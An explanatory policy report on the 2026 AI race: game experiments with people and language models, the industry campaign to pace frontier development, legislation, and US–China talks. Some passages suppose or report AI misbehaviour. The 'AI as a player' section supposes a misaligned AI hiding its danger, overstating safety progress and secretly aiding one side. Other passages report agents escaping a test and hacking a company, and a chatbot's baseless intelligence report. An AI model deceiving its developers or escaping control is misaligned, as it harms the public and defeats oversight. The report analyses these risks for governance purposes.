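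### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an AI race. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's past choices and progress.

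In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and nobody knew when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

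In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, but 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. In the two riskier groups, players therefore do far better if both always choose Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 units at a maximum risk of 60 percent, or 99 at 90 percent.

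Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. The results supported neither prediction that Fernández Domingos and Han had made before collecting data: that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, would affect how they played. They added the 10 percent group later, and it had a much larger share of South Africans than the 60 percent group, so the difference between 64 and 56 percent may not be due to the risk alone.

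The researchers then looked for other patterns and found most clearly that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if the other player had just done so. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, which is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for this is weaker. The result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Because the researchers found both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

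Copying each other can keep two players careful if both start that way, much as the threat of a renewed race sustains pacing between the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it can also keep both reckless after one reckless move.

The setback in this game affected only the winner, so a player who fell behind had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness. An AI disaster could harm everyone, including people who never joined the race. This shared danger would give each developer more reason to want its rivals to be careful, but would also let it impose part of its risk on others. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would race more or less if they shared the danger.

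### How language models play it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game in August 2026 with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

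GPT-5.4-nano, another OpenAI model, came close to the human average at 54 percent, but its choices depended much less on what its rival had just done. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This pattern is closer than the human one to the predictions of the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their results. In that model, Unsafe choices fall from 98 percent at a maximum risk of 60 percent to 2 percent at a maximum risk of 90 percent, at least when players reliably copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

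When Pham and colleagues described a model's character as willing to take risks instead of cautious, its rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to their choices. In a real race, the advice a company got from an AI might therefore depend heavily on which model it used and how it worded the request.

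Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. Armstrong and colleagues would usually expect more players to make a race more dangerous, but the share of Unsafe choices did not rise steadily. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. This is a weak test because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

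Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers swapped the code letters that stood for Safe and Unsafe, although the game stayed the same. Until someone runs similar checks on the seven models, their choices are better evidence of how they respond to a prompt than of how they would handle a real race.

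### AI as a player

The language models in these games played as companies, not as AIs with interests of their own. In the formal models, AI is only a source of risk. Armstrong and colleagues represent this risk as a probability of disaster, Fudenberg and Koh as a yearly hazard, and Roussel and colleagues as a fixed chance of a catastrophe and the loss it would cause. A misaligned AI that understood the race could influence all of these quantities, as well as what the players believe about them.

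A misaligned AI could start by hiding how dangerous it was. In the worked case, two firms that put the hazard at 2 percent would race, expecting future profits worth 14.3 years of current profit. If the true hazard were 10 percent, racing would be worth only 6.7 years to them, while pacing would have been worth 10. Developers also increasingly use AI for safety research, so a misaligned system might report more progress than it had made. Firms that carefully kept pace with the reported safety level would then already have passed the real one.

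An AI could also take sides. In Subversion's example, the weaker state could raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing. Secret help from an AI might raise that chance further, and a leading state that suspected such help would find it harder to justify a pause.

Open hostility would raise every player's estimate of the danger, which could move them from racing to pacing. A trustworthy AI could make pacing easier by helping each firm check what the other was building, since a rival would then have less time to race in secret.

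## The 2026 campaign by AI companies to slow down together

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. By September its head, Dario Amodei, was asking the whole industry to slow down, and several competitors had publicly agreed.

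### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Other developers had also left themselves room to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI confirms that the danger has changed and announces the adjustment. Google DeepMind has written that one developer's security measures lose much of their value unless others adopt them too. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic had likewise allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without such safeguards.

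Such a clause makes sense for the company that writes it, since strict safeguards at one developer do nothing to contain a rival's model. But it lets a company weaken its safeguards when a rival does, without requiring it to strengthen them when a rival strengthens its own. If every developer has such a clause, a single careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry.

Mengesha focuses mostly on what happens after a safeguard fails. Developers have no agreed way to raise the alarm, and none knows how the others would react. A developer that prepares by slowing its work, limiting what it releases or keeping staff on standby bears the cost itself, while everyone benefits, so each has a reason to free-ride. For example, if one of five developers spent $100 million on preparations that saved the group $300 million in expected losses, shared equally, it would get back only $60 million,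 so it does better by leaving the work to the others. If all five spent that much, each would get back $300 million.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped investing enough to avoid a catastrophe when they were unsure where the danger point was. AI developers disagree about where the danger point is for AI. They also gain from keeping their plans vague, because a precise trigger for action would limit their freedom to respond to competitors and regulators.

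Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for specific emergencies. A company that did not act on its plan could forfeit a bond. The registry would require much less trust than a joint slowdown, and a few companies in one country could start it. Mengesha concedes, however, that some companies might file plans they never meant to carry out.

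### The petition of July 2026

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models now wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

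A week later, employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording.

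The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down rather than an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatures are weak evidence that the companies would keep an agreement. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, so a company that planned to cheat could sign as readily as one that planned to comply. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Such knowledge would be useful in a trust dilemma, where each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

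### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced Amodei that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

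Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those early models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that with today's models, researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

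His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety promises, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
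3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with the plan within hours. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington called the plan a hoax.

On 29 September, President Trump brought Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each developer is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally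 binding, but it created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which asks for a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. It also could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability until its safety and security had improved to match.

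### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, since cartels also work by limiting what their members sell. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

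*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. An exemption broad enough to cover joint limits on training might also protect agreements on prices or wages. It would be safer for the government to set the limits itself, because companies could then follow them without making agreements with one another.

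A developer can delay its own model or publish its own test results without an antitrust exemption. But restraint hurts a company most when it acts alone, and antitrust law discourages the joint restraint that most companies say they would prefer.

### Measuring and checking progress

Any joint limit also needs a measure that works for every company's models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes one based on how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub> are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then:

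Log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a lower number means better prediction. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's aims to become less reliable. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

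Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, so the formula's numerator is 980 for both. If one model divides the text into 1,400 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. If the other divides it into 2,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.49, and it appears to be far past the limit. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

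Someone must also check that the companies report honestly. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements even though they would help competitors gauge its progress. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf says bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, and that evaluators earning a similar salary would be paid by Anthropic's own backers. Karpf compares the arrangement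 to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

Amodei's proposed law would solve part of this problem, because companies could not dismiss evaluators required by law, and official testers could block a model. The law would not by itself determine who pays the evaluators or stop them from taking jobs at the companies they check. Even a weak evaluator could make it harder to race in secret, and secret racing is what rivals most need to know about in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

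### Investors

Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to a photo caption in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In its prospectus, the company had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh the public good against profit, but shareholders who dislike a delay can still sell their shares.

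Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for delaying the training of its next model. Its shares had sold for $83 at the listing and fallen below that the following week. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay, they rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). One morning's price is weak evidence, and investors may have judged the delay too short to matter.

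Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return. The financial pressure extends well beyond the two companies, because roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. Voters who lost savings might blame a government that forced a long slowdown.

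### Developers outside the agreement

Any developer that does not join a slowdown can use it to catch up. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was 93 days behind the closed models in early December. If every closed developer paused for six weeks and the open-weight developers did not, the gap would shrink to 51 days. It might shrink less, because some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones and would have no better answers to copy during the pause.

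Many American policymakers consider the fear of giving China the lead reason enough not to slow down. Amodei shares the fear. He rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he notes that the leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. He proposes tighter chip export controls so that American companies can slow down and still stay ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

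This is a good argument for a delay of weeks or a few months. It is weaker for the year or two that Amodei would like. A delay that long could use up the whole lead unless export controls slowed China by about as much. The controls may also make China less willing to cooperate, and his third step depends on its cooperation.

The companies that support pacing have not agreed on a method either. The Information's *OpenAI's ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to his staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to accept one.

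### What had changed by December 2026

AI companies kept releasing new models despite the campaign. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of that month. On 17 November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked them first and second in the world.

Anthropic showed the clearest restraint, and the main effects will come in 2027. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready by January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others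 to follow, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Anthropic also adopted a short version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use the model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the law. According to The Straits Times, the difference is a sign of the pressure on developers to keep up.

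METR's finding gives a rough idea of how much the wait delays a company. If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast with AI's help as without, two weeks of research without any AI would set the company back by about one week. The actual delay is smaller, because researchers can keep using older models. By the same reasoning, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set the company back by at most 30 to 45 days. A 14-day wait gives evaluators a little time to examine a new model before the company uses it to develop the next one, but it hardly slows the race.

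OpenAI has also paused its own training at least once. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced the company to do so, although the pause was a response to an accident and not part of a joint plan.

Anthropic describes its new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. In Pettit's terms, it has reported an intention without giving up the right to change its mind. This is more honest than making a promise it might break, but it gives rivals less to rely on, especially after the reversal in February.

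### Whether Anthropic should lead the campaign

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and he was not worried enough to delay the stock listing. Karpf also argues that the plan benefits Anthropic, since the government would require rival companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses.

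Amodei's proposals differ in how much they would favor large companies. A small newcomer might not be able to afford audits and permanent evaluators, though the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A limit on capability would have the opposite effect, because it would stop the leader first and let the others continue until they reached the limit. Amodei also opposes using the law to shield AI companies from lawsuits or to stop states from passing stricter rules, and a company interested only in protecting itself would probably want both.

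On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

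Amodei's defense is that a successful and careful company leads the others to improve, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

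Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example makes other companies race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also set an example, though less effectively. This weakens his case for staying in front because, if he is right about recruitment, Anthropic could give up part of its lead and still keep much of its influence.

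### Laws that would bind every company

A law could solve several of these problems, because it would bind companies that never signed anything, and none of them would lose ground to an American rival by obeying it. The US government has already shown that it can hold models back. In the summer of 2026, it had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of another, though Nolan reports that it did so with few rules or explanations.

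By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, but none had become law. According to the news site Transformer, all three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Only the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so it is the closest to a pacing law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

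Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but Amodei warned in September of agents that could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Even a law that took effect quickly would not stop a developer in China from training a model there.

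### The joint statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI did act together on a narrower problem. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which Ma (2026) calls rare in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

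They also plan to move their own systems to newer encryption standards, which do not share the weaknesses, by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected. A company that changes its encryption protects itself whether or not its rival does the same, much like a country that eliminated smallpox at home. Each company also gives up little by keeping the weaknesses secret, since both depend on a secure internet and neither was selling the discovery, whereas a slowdown in training would require them to give up something they compete over.

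The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument closely resembles the case against pacing AI, but it is stronger for cryptography. A flaw in an encryption method exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so finding it early gives defenders time to replace the method, whereas a dangerous AI model does not exist until someone trains it.

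## Rivalry and talks between the United States and China over AI

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI, so any plan to contain it, or to slow it down for long, needs both governments. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for reporting accidents, but did not agree to limit what either country builds.

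### Agreements before 2026

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The non-binding declaration warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and named difficulty controlling them as one possible cause.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the summit, while the British government thought the statement did not adequately address national security and global governance.

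### The September summit

The two governments had already found one point of agreement before Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva. Officials held an AI dialogue shortly before the summit, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The dialogue was the first under Trump and followed a 2024 meeting in Geneva.

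After the summit, the White House published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table compares their passages on AI, using the American wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

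| Point | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Both agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

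The wording is so close that the two sides must have worked from a common text. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China kept calling it AI. These differences change very little in practice, because neither list obliges anyone to do more than talk. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

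The incident channel could be the most useful result. If an AI escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick and believable warning could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what notice each side would have to give the other. Wang (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary for the Chinese site Huxiu, adds that Bessent leads for the United States while China has not named anyone to answer the line. China wants the two sides to agree on what counts as a serious threat, so that Washington cannot set the threshold alone.

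The threshold for reporting is hard to choose. Wang cites a British research group, CLTR, that counted 306 cases in July 2026 of AI systems escaping their users' control. A duty to report every case would have meant about ten messages a day, and the serious ones might have gone unnoticed. If the threshold is too high, a government can keep quiet until it is sure, which is roughly what China did in January 2020. The International Health Regulations at least set deadlines for reporting an outbreak, while the AI channel has none so far.

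Wang traces the channel to a near miss in the spring of 2026, during the American conflict with Iran. An intelligence analyst in US special operations used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot generated a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, citing four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

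Wang's evidence that this led to the channel is mainly the timing, since Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York two days after CNN's story. That evidence is rather thin, and AI was already at the top of the summit's agenda on 14 September because of fears of a catastrophe, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Still, the case shows how an AI's mistake could start a fight between two states when neither wants one.

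### The talks in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, and this time the accounts differ much more. The American version comes from what officials told reporters. Trump said that both leaders saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In a television interview the next day, Bessent described a pledge on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese version comes from the state news agency, Xinhua, which published reports in English, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026).

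| Subject | American officials | Chinese state media |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | People must always take part, and AI must not start major military action by itself | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent spoke only of military decisions | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
| Guardrails | Trump said some were needed | No mention, though Xi called for coordination against safety risks |
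| Closer cooperation on AI | Trump spoke of shared guardrails | Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence" (in the Chinese text only) |

At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The military pledge may well be real, but only one side has reported it. Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions it, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work. The Chinese accounts also leave out the AI Dialogue due that month and any progress on the incident channel. By early December, the two governments' shared written record on AI therefore consisted of the matching passages from September, and they had published no AI agreement that both had signed.

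Even a signed version of the military pledge would not have prevented the near miss over the Chinese ship. People took part in every stage of that operation, and they nearly went ahead because they believed the chatbot.

### Chips, copied models and military use

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chip sales to China. The new rules also cover chips in other countries' data centers, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a license, but Bessent said China had ordered few because it wants to build its own. According to Wang, the US trade representative kept chip controls off the agenda of the September talks. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new rules to strain the détente.

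The controls aim to widen America's lead by limiting Chinese developers' computing power. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cited an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cited an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power for AI as China.

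Chinese models have stayed close all the same. Wang cites figures from Stanford's AI Index for 2026, based on a website where users compare two models' answers. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. In this rating system, a model that leads by *d* points should win a comparison with probability:

1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

A lead of 39 points means that users prefer the leading model's answer only about 56 percent of the time. But these preferences are a poor guide to skill at hacking or research, where the gap may be larger.

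Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. China did not reject the talks or the summit over the accusation, and its negotiators arrived in New York less than two weeks later. Another explanation for the narrow gap is that the controls push Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes computing power, and that executives at Chinese developers say the chip shortage is their main constraint.

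Military uses of AI make restraint riskier for both countries. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces are buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The ship incident shows that American forces also rely on commercial-style chatbots. When one model can write software, plan logistics and find flaws in an enemy's network, a government that gives up a better model for safety's sake also loses military capability.

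In *2028*, Anthropic asks for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. That is about four to eight times the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in December. Anthropic argues that if rivals were close behind, companies would rush out models without proper tests and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the first half of this argument, because in it the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. If the two sides consider each other's success as bad as a disaster, raising the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 percent. The second half is weaker, because a state that is far behind may race even when the leader pauses, as in the Subversion world that Roussel and colleagues describe. China would also have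 reason to doubt that a country with a two-year lead would keep its promises once that lead had grown. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, which hold back its competitors.

### Why each side reads restraint as a tactic

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei proposed tighter chip controls alongside the slowdown and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Collins (2026) reports in TechRadar that the Chinese foreign ministry called this "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt global efforts to govern AI.

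This reaction makes sense from Beijing's point of view. Under the plan, American companies would slow down voluntarily and could speed up again whenever they liked, while Chinese companies would be forced to slow down. Even a Chinese official who took the danger of misaligned AI very seriously might conclude that the proposal was meant to keep the United States ahead.

Trump refused to slow down because China would catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. Xi's repeated calls for human control also invite suspicion, because the country that is behind gains most from a pause. Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg reports, and Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models. An American official could see this as Beijing urging its rival to be cautious while China keeps racing.

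Both governments have a point, because a call for restraint reveals little if a state would probably make it whether or not it was sincere. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China would hold back if America did. Suppose also that a sincere China would call for restraint 90 percent of the time, and an insincere one 80 percent of the time. The call should then raise the American estimate only to 43 percent. In the trust dilemma with a temptation of 2, a state should hold back only if that estimate is above 50 percent, so the United States would still race.

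A riskier step would be more convincing. China could, for example, open its largest data centers to inspectors. If a sincere government would do this 60 percent of the time and an insincere one 10 percent, the step would raise the estimated chance that China is sincere to 80 percent. The United States could send a similar signal by relaxing its chip controls. But inspections expose secrets, and extra chips would help China race if it were insincere, so the steps that would build the most trust would also do the most damage if that trust were misplaced. Small, reversible steps, such as publishing test results or reporting a minor accident, are a safer way to begin.

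### Whether the two can cooperate

GCSP's article argues for limited agreements. It finds that governments with very different politics worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on vital systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. China, the United States and others are also moving toward similar remedies, such as testing models before release and reporting serious incidents quickly.

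This agreement offers less defense against misaligned AI than it appears to. The first three dangers mostly concern what people would do with AI, and a deal to keep models from terrorists unites the two governments against a third party. The article calls loss of control the most debated danger and the hardest to define, and guarding against it would restrict the two governments' own companies. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, so a shared interest in survival would not persuade him to accept such restrictions.

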